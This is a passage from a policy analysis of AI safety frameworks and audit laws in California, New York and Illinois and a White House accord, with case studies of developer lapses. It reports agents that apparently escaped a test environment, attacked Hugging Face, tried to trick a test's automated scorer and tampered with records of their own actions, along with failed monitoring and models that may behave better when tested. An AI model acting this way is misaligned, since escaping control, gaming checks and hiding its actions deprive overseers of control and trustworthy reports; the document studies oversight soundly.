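Meta avoided the EU's Code by not signing it, but large developers can't opt out of state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California and New York leave developers to report on themselves, while Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. No federal law requires outside audits, but six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

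For each rule, it helps to ask what the developer must show, who receives it and who checks whether it is true.

### California's missing audit

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check whether they complied with the bill's safety rules. The attorney general could have demanded the unredacted audit report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection, which did not concern audits, was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

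An audit requirement reappeared in a 2025 draft of SB 53, with a start date of 2030, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. The final law relies on the developer's own framework and reports, which no outsider has to confirm, and on the attorney general's power to sue.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims.

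This is a good argument for starting with documents, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 creates no inspectors, and the state began investigating OpenAI only after the company had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The argument about evidence also supports some adherence checks. If nobody checks the reports, California will learn much more about what companies write than about whether they do it, which legislators would need to know before deciding on an audit.

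Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly agree. They write that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Three contributors to their report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so it comes from people close to both the companies and the officials who receive their documents.

### New York's similar law

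New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. The version that reached the state Senate in March 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers would have had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The records would have helped anyone checking adherence later, because a reviewer can do little if a company never wrote down how it ran a test.

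Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois, New York and California laws as versions of one template. New York gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits.

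A later bill in the New York State Senate would add a third-party verifier, who would see everything the developer had submitted to the state and unredacted versions of what it had published. The verifier would then report whether its findings were inconsistent with the developer's statements about its risks or about following its framework.

This design is clever because it would directly test whether documents are enough. If verifiers rarely found inconsistencies over several years, the state could reasonably drop the requirement and rely on the documents. If they often found them, officials would know which statements to distrust.

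### How Illinois came to require an audit

In February 2025, Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative in Illinois, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). It would have had an outside auditor assess each year whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol, which is almost purely an adherence assessment. The bill didn't become law, but Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House.

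SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Compromise won the bill some of that support. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how companies could protect confidential information, and they delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

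The final law doesn't resolve the trade associations' complaint about missing auditing standards, because it doesn't appoint anyone to write them. Mondaq notes that the Trump administration also opposed the law, because the administration objects to any state regulation of AI developers.

At the signing on 6 July, Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald reported him as saying that the government had neither banned those technologies nor left them alone, but had built safeguards so that people could trust them. The comparison is a good argument for having safeguards but a weaker one for this safeguard, because governments write many of the standards that aviation inspectors apply, whereas an Illinois auditor will mostly apply standards that the company wrote for itself.

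OpenAI has endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies covered by the state laws already have to meet similar rules in three large states, so a federal law on the same lines would cost them little extra. The audit is the main requirement they don't already face in California or New York.

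### What the Illinois auditor must judge

Section 10 of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that section. Section 10 also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit includes an adherence assessment. The audit covers the developer's other duties under Section 10 too, but not its duties outside that section.

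| Question | Must the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes |
| Did it publish its framework and transparency reports, and explain material changes to the framework within 30 days? | Yes |
| Did it send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use? | Yes |
| Did it make false statements about its risks or about following its framework? | Yes |
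| Do its internal controls work, and do the senior staff responsible have enough authority? | Yes, in a "detailed assessment" |
| Did it report critical safety incidents to the state on time? | No, because that duty is in Section 15 |
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable? | No |

The omission of incident reporting is odd, because an auditor who reads a company's internal records is well placed to notice an incident that the company should have reported. The auditor may still find one, because each framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, but the law doesn't require the auditor to compare the company's records with its reports to the state.

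The law addresses adequacy only indirectly. A framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. An auditor would therefore check whether that review took place as described, but wouldn't have to agree with its conclusion. The enacted audit clause also doesn't require auditors to certify that no risk is "unreasonable", which weakens one of Bos's objections.

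Auditors will still need judgement. They must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement, but the law defines neither term. If a company tested only 14 of its 20 security measures on schedule, one auditor might call that a material deviation, while another might decide the company had substantially complied because the 14 were the important ones. If auditors interpret the terms generously, a company could pass while breaking many small promises and perhaps one or two large ones.

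Assessing internal controls can reveal weaknesses that a check of past conduct alone would miss. A company may have kept every promise this year only because a conscientious manager happened to be in charge, or because no awkward test result came up. If that manager has no power to delay a release, the auditor should say so even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What the Illinois auditor may see

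The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. This should cover test logs, approval records and release decisions, which are most of what an auditor needs to find a skipped test. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

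These rules are a reasonable response to the risk of leaks, but a company could use them to slow the auditor down. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of log entries with a framework. The act doesn't provide a way to settle disputes about what is reasonably necessary. The auditor's main protection is that the report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader could tell if the auditor had seen very little.

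The act also refers to materials and doesn't expressly give auditors a right to interview staff, watch them work or run tests on a model. Most auditors would presumably insist on interviews, and a company that refused them would look bad. But an employee who speaks frankly may be taking a risk, because the act protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients. An engineer who told the auditor that colleagues had changed a performance level after an early test run might therefore have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

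*Latham & Watkins' Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI (2026)* calls Illinois's law the first in the United States to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it isn't clear whether a joint business group, such as the one Accenture runs with Anthropic, would. Illinois officials could remove much of the doubt by publishing their interpretation before 2028.

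### Who receives the audit report

The auditor gives the report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and can remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

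Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the act expressly gives them only a redacted version. SB 1047 would have been stronger, since it would have given California's attorney general the unredacted report on request. Illinois lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain full copies sometimes, because the act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests. The attorney general could probably demand one in an investigation, but officials may need the full report to decide whether to investigate.

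A company can't lawfully redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. But findings about failed security measures are both embarrassing and sensitive, and an official who sees a page redacted for "cybersecurity" can't easily tell which reason mattered more. The simplest improvement would be for companies to send the state the unredacted report and publish the redacted one, as they already do with frameworks under the EU's Code.

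Timing is another weakness, because the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't tie it to a model's release. The auditor also has no duty to warn the state about a serious breach, so the developer could learn of one a month before officials do.

Even so, Illinois officials will receive an account of adherence that the developer didn't write, which officials in California and New York don't routinely get. The public versions may also matter to other readers. DLA Piper (2026) asks whether they will affect vendors and customers that offer tools built on the audited models. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, might prefer the one whose developer had no material deviations.

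A company that breaks its framework or fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable audit report would give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case, which makes the penalty for breaking a framework more credible than in California. That risk also gives companies a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

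### A federal substitute could drop the adherence check

A developer may be able to satisfy the Illinois act by complying with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois must first designate the federal rule, and the rule must include independent audits. However, the act describes those audits as covering the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", without mentioning whether the developer followed its framework.

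Under such a federal rule, an auditor might confirm that a company had assessed its cyber risks properly and reported its incidents, but never check whether it had kept its promised safeguards running. Illinois could argue that an audit without an adherence check isn't "substantially equivalent" to the one it requires. But the wording also allows the opposite reading, which companies would have an obvious reason to prefer.

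No federal law yet raises this choice. Proposals before Congress include Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full title contains "Independent Evaluation." Any law Congress passes will need to specify what the independent evaluator evaluates.

### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

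Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits in California from 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an audit of the controls they use to do so would probably be covered. The auditor must report whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limitations.

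AB 1405's independence rules are more precise than Illinois's. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or accept a job when a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect its objectivity. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matters under audit. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

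SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an Independent Verification Organization, or IVO. Using one may help a company in court. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The laws' sponsors gave reasons that would support going further. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But these laws still let a company assess itself, provided that it doesn't hire anyone else to do it. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California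 had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

California has a sensible case for setting rules for auditors first. If a state requires audits before it has such rules, companies can hire almost anyone, and the public may trust a weak report. The risk is that few companies will volunteer, leaving auditors with hardly any work. The legal advantage may persuade some, but the word "relevant" leaves that advantage vague, and an audit that found problems could help the person suing. Demand from Illinois may matter more. SB 813 directs the state to limit duplication by accepting work that companies commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements, so a company might be able to use much of one audit in both states.

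California does require some outside audits. In the same week, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The state doesn't require such audits of developers' promises about biological weapons or loss of control. The reason may be partly practical, since people know more about how to judge harm to children than a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

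On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. The state must publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to advise, with outside experts, on whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and whether they should verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Regulation based on that advice could restore something like the audit that California dropped in 2025, with better rules about who may conduct it.

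### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which has signed the EU's Code, is not among the signatories. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of "controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

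1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
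4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer partly overlaps with an adherence assessment. If a company's framework promises to monitor for cyber misuse, an auditor who tests the monitoring will learn whether the company kept that promise, and perhaps whether the monitoring works well. But the accord doesn't mention safety frameworks, and many commitments in them aren't controls in this sense. The audit might not cover a promise to consult outside experts before a release or to publish a risk assessment. The company also decides what its controls are intended to do, so it could make the audit easier by setting less demanding goals for them.

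Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review notes that it contains no penalties, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish the auditors' reports or send them to the government. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

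The accord is separate from the federal government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has kept the details of that scheme from the public.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified approval. It likes the flexibility, especially that companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for the government to license any. It thinks audits could reveal flaws in a company's processes before anyone gets hurt and help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. It also suggests that the promises might have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly made them and then broke them.

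Cato objects mainly to the government's role. The accord doesn't specify who decides whether a control is "robust", what sanctions a company could face or whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. Cato fears that these gaps give the executive too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. Cato also notes that the accord wouldn't bind a new frontier company, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that may one day apply to them.

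These are serious problems, but the weakness most relevant to adherence is that the FTC would have to find out about a broken promise before it could act. If the audit report goes only to the board, the agency might learn of a failure from a whistleblower, a leak or an accident, much as it would without an audit. Cato's preference for letting companies choose their own auditors makes this worse, since outsiders could not easily tell whether the auditor had been strict.

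Some officials want more than self-policing. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include the FTC's chairman. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said the government wouldn't just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, and its charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to disclose security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Democratic critics said a task force couldn't replace enforceable safeguards.

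### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the resulting pledge to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

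The pledge is vaguer than the accord about the auditor's job. Its phrase "monitoring model safety" could mean assessing whether controls work, which requires access to a company's systems and records, or it could mean testing the finished model, which would reveal little about adherence. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before settling the standards the auditors will apply. That could help if an auditor points out that a draft standard is too vague to check, but an auditor who helps write the standards will find it harder to criticise them later.

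Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A published contract or summary would be a better sign than the announcement of a hire if it set out what the auditor may see, whether the auditor will check the company's framework and who will receive the full findings.

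The table compares these rules with the EU's Code.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Who receives it | Who checks adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Framework, Model Reports and incident reports | AI Office | The developer, in a yearly self-assessment that the AI Office can probably request |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | The public or the Office of Emergency Services, depending on the document | No one routinely; the attorney general can investigate |
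| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public or a state office, depending on the document | No one routinely; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much the same as in California, plus an audit report | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general, who receive a redacted audit report | An independent auditor chosen by the developer |
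| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (register from 2027, compulsory from 2029) | Nothing, unless it chooses an audit | The developer, and possibly a court | A registered auditor, if the developer hires one |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Whether its controls work as intended | An independent board committee | An outside auditor or evaluator chosen by the developer, but only where promises overlap with controls |

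## Whether documents alone reveal a broken commitment

Whether independent checks add safety beyond document review depends partly on whether an official who read a developer's documents carefully would notice a broken promise. Several alleged or admitted lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI have become public since 2024. Outsiders found some of them by comparing a company's documents with one another. Nobody could have found the two most serious failures that way, because the companies themselves hadn't noticed them at first.

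### A possible breach in OpenAI's own system card

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises several protections at that level, including one meant to catch a model that deceives or works against its developers while the company uses it heavily for internal research.

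*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without that protection. OpenAI replied that it had complied with California's SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework. It said the protection was necessary only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy.

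OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes much of the evidence on both sides public. In it, OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber ability alone requires the protection. OpenAI also writes that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

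The claim about autonomy is harder to assess. OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes results from simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that American government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. The model could have improved and still fallen short of the level OpenAI had in mind, but these passages would have given an official good reason to ask what that level was.

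Reading documents was enough for an outside group to identify a possible breach within a week of the release, but it can't settle the dispute. An assessor could check the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions, to see whether the group applied the autonomy condition before the release or someone thought of it after noticing that the protection was missing. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

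The card also contained an early warning. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring could not adequately protect against harm from internal use, and five months later its agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator who read the card in February could have asked what safeguards the company would install before it tested more autonomous models.

### Promises to publish

Documents are most useful for checking a commitment when the commitment is to publish a document. Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage risk report, which assesses whether a model might covertly undermine people's work, for any new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, so anyone could see that it had kept this promise.

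Outsiders can often spot a late report too. Anthropic's framework that spring required it to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of beginning to use certain riskier models internally. It began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published the discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. Some partner companies had received the model weeks before the discussion came out. Critics worked this out from Anthropic's own publications and argued that the discussion was late.

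Anthropic has possible defences. Giving a model to selected companies may not be "public" deployment, and the extra risk from using Mythos internally may not have been "significant", as the framework required for the 30-day limit to apply. The framework also set no deadline for deciding whether a model belonged in the riskier group, so Anthropic could have delayed the start of the 30 days by deciding late. An adherence assessor could find out when Anthropic made that decision, but would still have to interpret the vague words "public" and "significant".

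In 2025 a journalist compared versions of Anthropic's policy and argued that the company had released Claude 4 Opus without meeting a requirement in its original framework. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had discussed the change to this requirement in a marked-up PDF but hadn't highlighted it on its version history page. Anthropic had rewritten the promise more than broken it, and an official with both versions could have found the change in an afternoon.

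### Four lapses Anthropic found in a self-assessment

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways in which it had not met the full letter of the text:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others, without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
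- In one area, it hadn't designed its evaluations to establish the promised safety margin, which was supposed to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is easier to believe of a three-day delay than of the weak testing. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model, but no outsider confirmed this.

Anthropic had already recorded the weak testing in an internal report on the model's capabilities. A regulator with that report could have found at least one of the four lapses without an adherence assessment, if it knew which techniques to look for. This is good evidence for giving regulators internal documents as well as public ones, and also for self-assessment. Anthropic's own review found lapses that outsiders had little chance of finding, and it led the company to conclude that it needed to track compliance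 better.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model might help people make biological weapons. Since May 2025 these have included classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any of the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

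The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without the logging, nobody could find suspicious conversations later except by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic then had one of its models search every message the contractors and its own teams had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

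A company can have good reasons to turn filters off for some testers. In plans it published in October 2024 and described as non-binding, Anthropic expected to compensate by vetting those testers closely. On the contractor platforms, outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them. Whether or not this broke the policy's wording, the protection Anthropic had told people to expect was missing.

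Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into the gap. The report is more than 100 pages long and is supposed to weigh the models' abilities against the measures to control them. But Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so an official could have read every page, including the redacted ones, without learning that the filters were off. The company disclosed the gap on 14 August and raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

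Follow-up questions might have helped, but only if they were very specific. Anthropic would probably have answered yes in good faith if asked whether its filters were running. Staff might have checked if asked to list every way someone outside the company could reach a model and to confirm that the filters worked on each. An auditor could have gone further and sent a harmful test request through each route. Even an auditor with full access to the filter logs could have missed the problem, because the logs didn't include the contractors' conversations.

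Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which suggests that the problem was much harder to detect than to fix.

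### An attack OpenAI didn't notice

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, critics accused the company of breaking two promises in its Preparedness Framework. The first was to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several safety experts who thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether they had. In September the company called Astra its first Critical model, so it evidently hadn't classified the July models as Critical.

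OpenAI could argue from the wording that its models did not meet the Critical threshold. A Critical model must be able to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder, who thinks the models met the threshold, conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. An assessor would want to see whether and when OpenAI tested the unreleased model against the Critical threshold, and who approved the result.

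The second promise was the protection against misaligned models that the Midas Project had asked about in February. OpenAI had said then that the protection applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The July agents worked independently for days, so the promise seems to have covered them even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI has since acknowledged that models in internal tests ran without the same type of safeguards as its public models, and its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it may have installed the promised protection and found that it didn't work. Only internal records could show whether OpenAI installed it.

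Reading OpenAI's documents at the time would not have revealed the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Regulators who depend on incident reports from OpenAI would have had nothing to read before that date.

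Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how a cybersecurity test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers as legitimate. Some tampered with the records of their own actions. Early accounts had described the agents as stealing the test's answers, but they could already produce answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore not address the main problem.

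OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of this it would have disclosed without the outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI staff have said the activity leading to the attack began in May. It also concerned how the agents behaved and reasoned, not whether OpenAI had kept the promises in its framework.

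### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a more direct comparison because the reviewers had both the documents and some of the underlying evidence. According to METR (2025), its requests for more evidence about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report led to several revisions of both the report and the review. Someone who read only the published version would not have known what the earlier drafts lacked.

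METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for unintended and harmful tendencies, had missed. METR suspected that the assessment might have missed more, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

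Two criticisms in METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report show what a reviewer gains from different kinds of access. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do the research alone, a point an expert could have made from the report itself. METR also objected that a missing answer in the staff survey had been counted as a "no", which only someone who knew more about the survey than Anthropic's summary contained could have spotted.

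METR reviewed only the section on automated research, not the one on biological weapons, so its review doesn't show whether an outside reviewer would have found the contractor platforms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, which disclosed the gap, but The Next Web noted that it hadn't.

Anthropic checked a draft of the August report by giving one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published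 the report anyway.

Regulators shouldn't treat approval from a developer's own model as reassuring, because the model is not an independent reviewer. Its criticisms are more informative, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want them. The model could make them only because it had the internal records to compare with the draft.

### The promised compliance reviews

None of these outside reviews checked whether a developer had followed its framework. Anthropic and G42 had both promised reviews that would check this, but neither appears to have published findings from one.

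According to Aletihad, G42's framework committed the company to yearly external reviews of its compliance, internal audits and a public transparency report. G42 has published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers the company's internal councils, risk assessments before development and release, and attacks on its own systems. This information is useful, but it is again G42's own account.

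Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, covers external review under its rules for Risk Reports, so reviewers mainly judge the company's account of its risks rather than its adherence to the policy.

The two companies may have commissioned compliance reviews without publishing the results. Either way, no public result from AI developers shows how many lapses such a review finds. The best direct evidence comes from self-assessments and outside reviews with a different purpose.

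### The lapses nobody found

The table lists how each case came to light and what an official could have learned from documents beforehand.

| Case | How it came to light | What the documents could have shown earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four lapses, 2024 | The company's self-assessment | The weak testing, in an internal report |
| Anthropic's changed requirement, 2025 | A journalist compared versions | The whole change |
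| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | A watchdog alleged a breach | A possible breach |
| Mythos Preview discussion, 2026 | Critics compared dates | A possible delay |
| Contractor filters, 2025–2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | Nothing |
| Contractors' stolen key, 2026 | An outside tip | Nothing |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | The victim disclosed it, then OpenAI did | The weakness of OpenAI's monitoring |

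None of these cases is known to have come to light through an employee. But Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its policy to the executive responsible for that policy, and in 2026 it added a way to make informal inquiries. These reports stay inside the company, so an employee may have prompted one of its disclosures without the public knowing.

Documents probably reveal less than half of all broken promises, even though they reveal about half of those in the table. The table contains only lapses that someone found and made public. It would omit a skipped test that left no trace in any document and harmed nobody, if the team kept quiet about it. Since outsiders can read published documents at any time, most of the missing lapses are probably ones that documents don't show.

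The table also makes Anthropic look unusually careless, possibly because it is unusually open about its lapses. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. A company that doesn't look for lapses has none to disclose, and of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got 0% for involving internal auditors. Precise promises can also make a company look more careless, because they make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic could be three days late only because it had promised to test every three months and not just "regularly".

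Even a large internal search can leave the total number of incidents uncertain. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cybersecurity incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. The Office of Rep. Casar asked which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, the rate can't be applied to the company's other work. Anthropic also said that finding the contractor gap made it think other, similar problems were more likely.

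Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Outsiders mostly had public documents, while a regulator may receive unredacted ones and can ask questions, so it should find more than they did. But unredacted documents wouldn't have revealed the problem with the contractor filters, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Two of the cases are also disputed, and OpenAI or Anthropic may turn out to have kept its promise.

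A regulator could estimate how many lapses go undetected by having two teams check the same companies separately, as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one team finds 12 lapses from documents, another finds 20 from internal records, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's lapses. If it also found half of all lapses, there were about 40, including 14 that neither team found. The total would probably be higher, because a well-hidden lapse is hard for either team to find. No regulator has published such a comparison of AI developers.

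### An illustrative calculation

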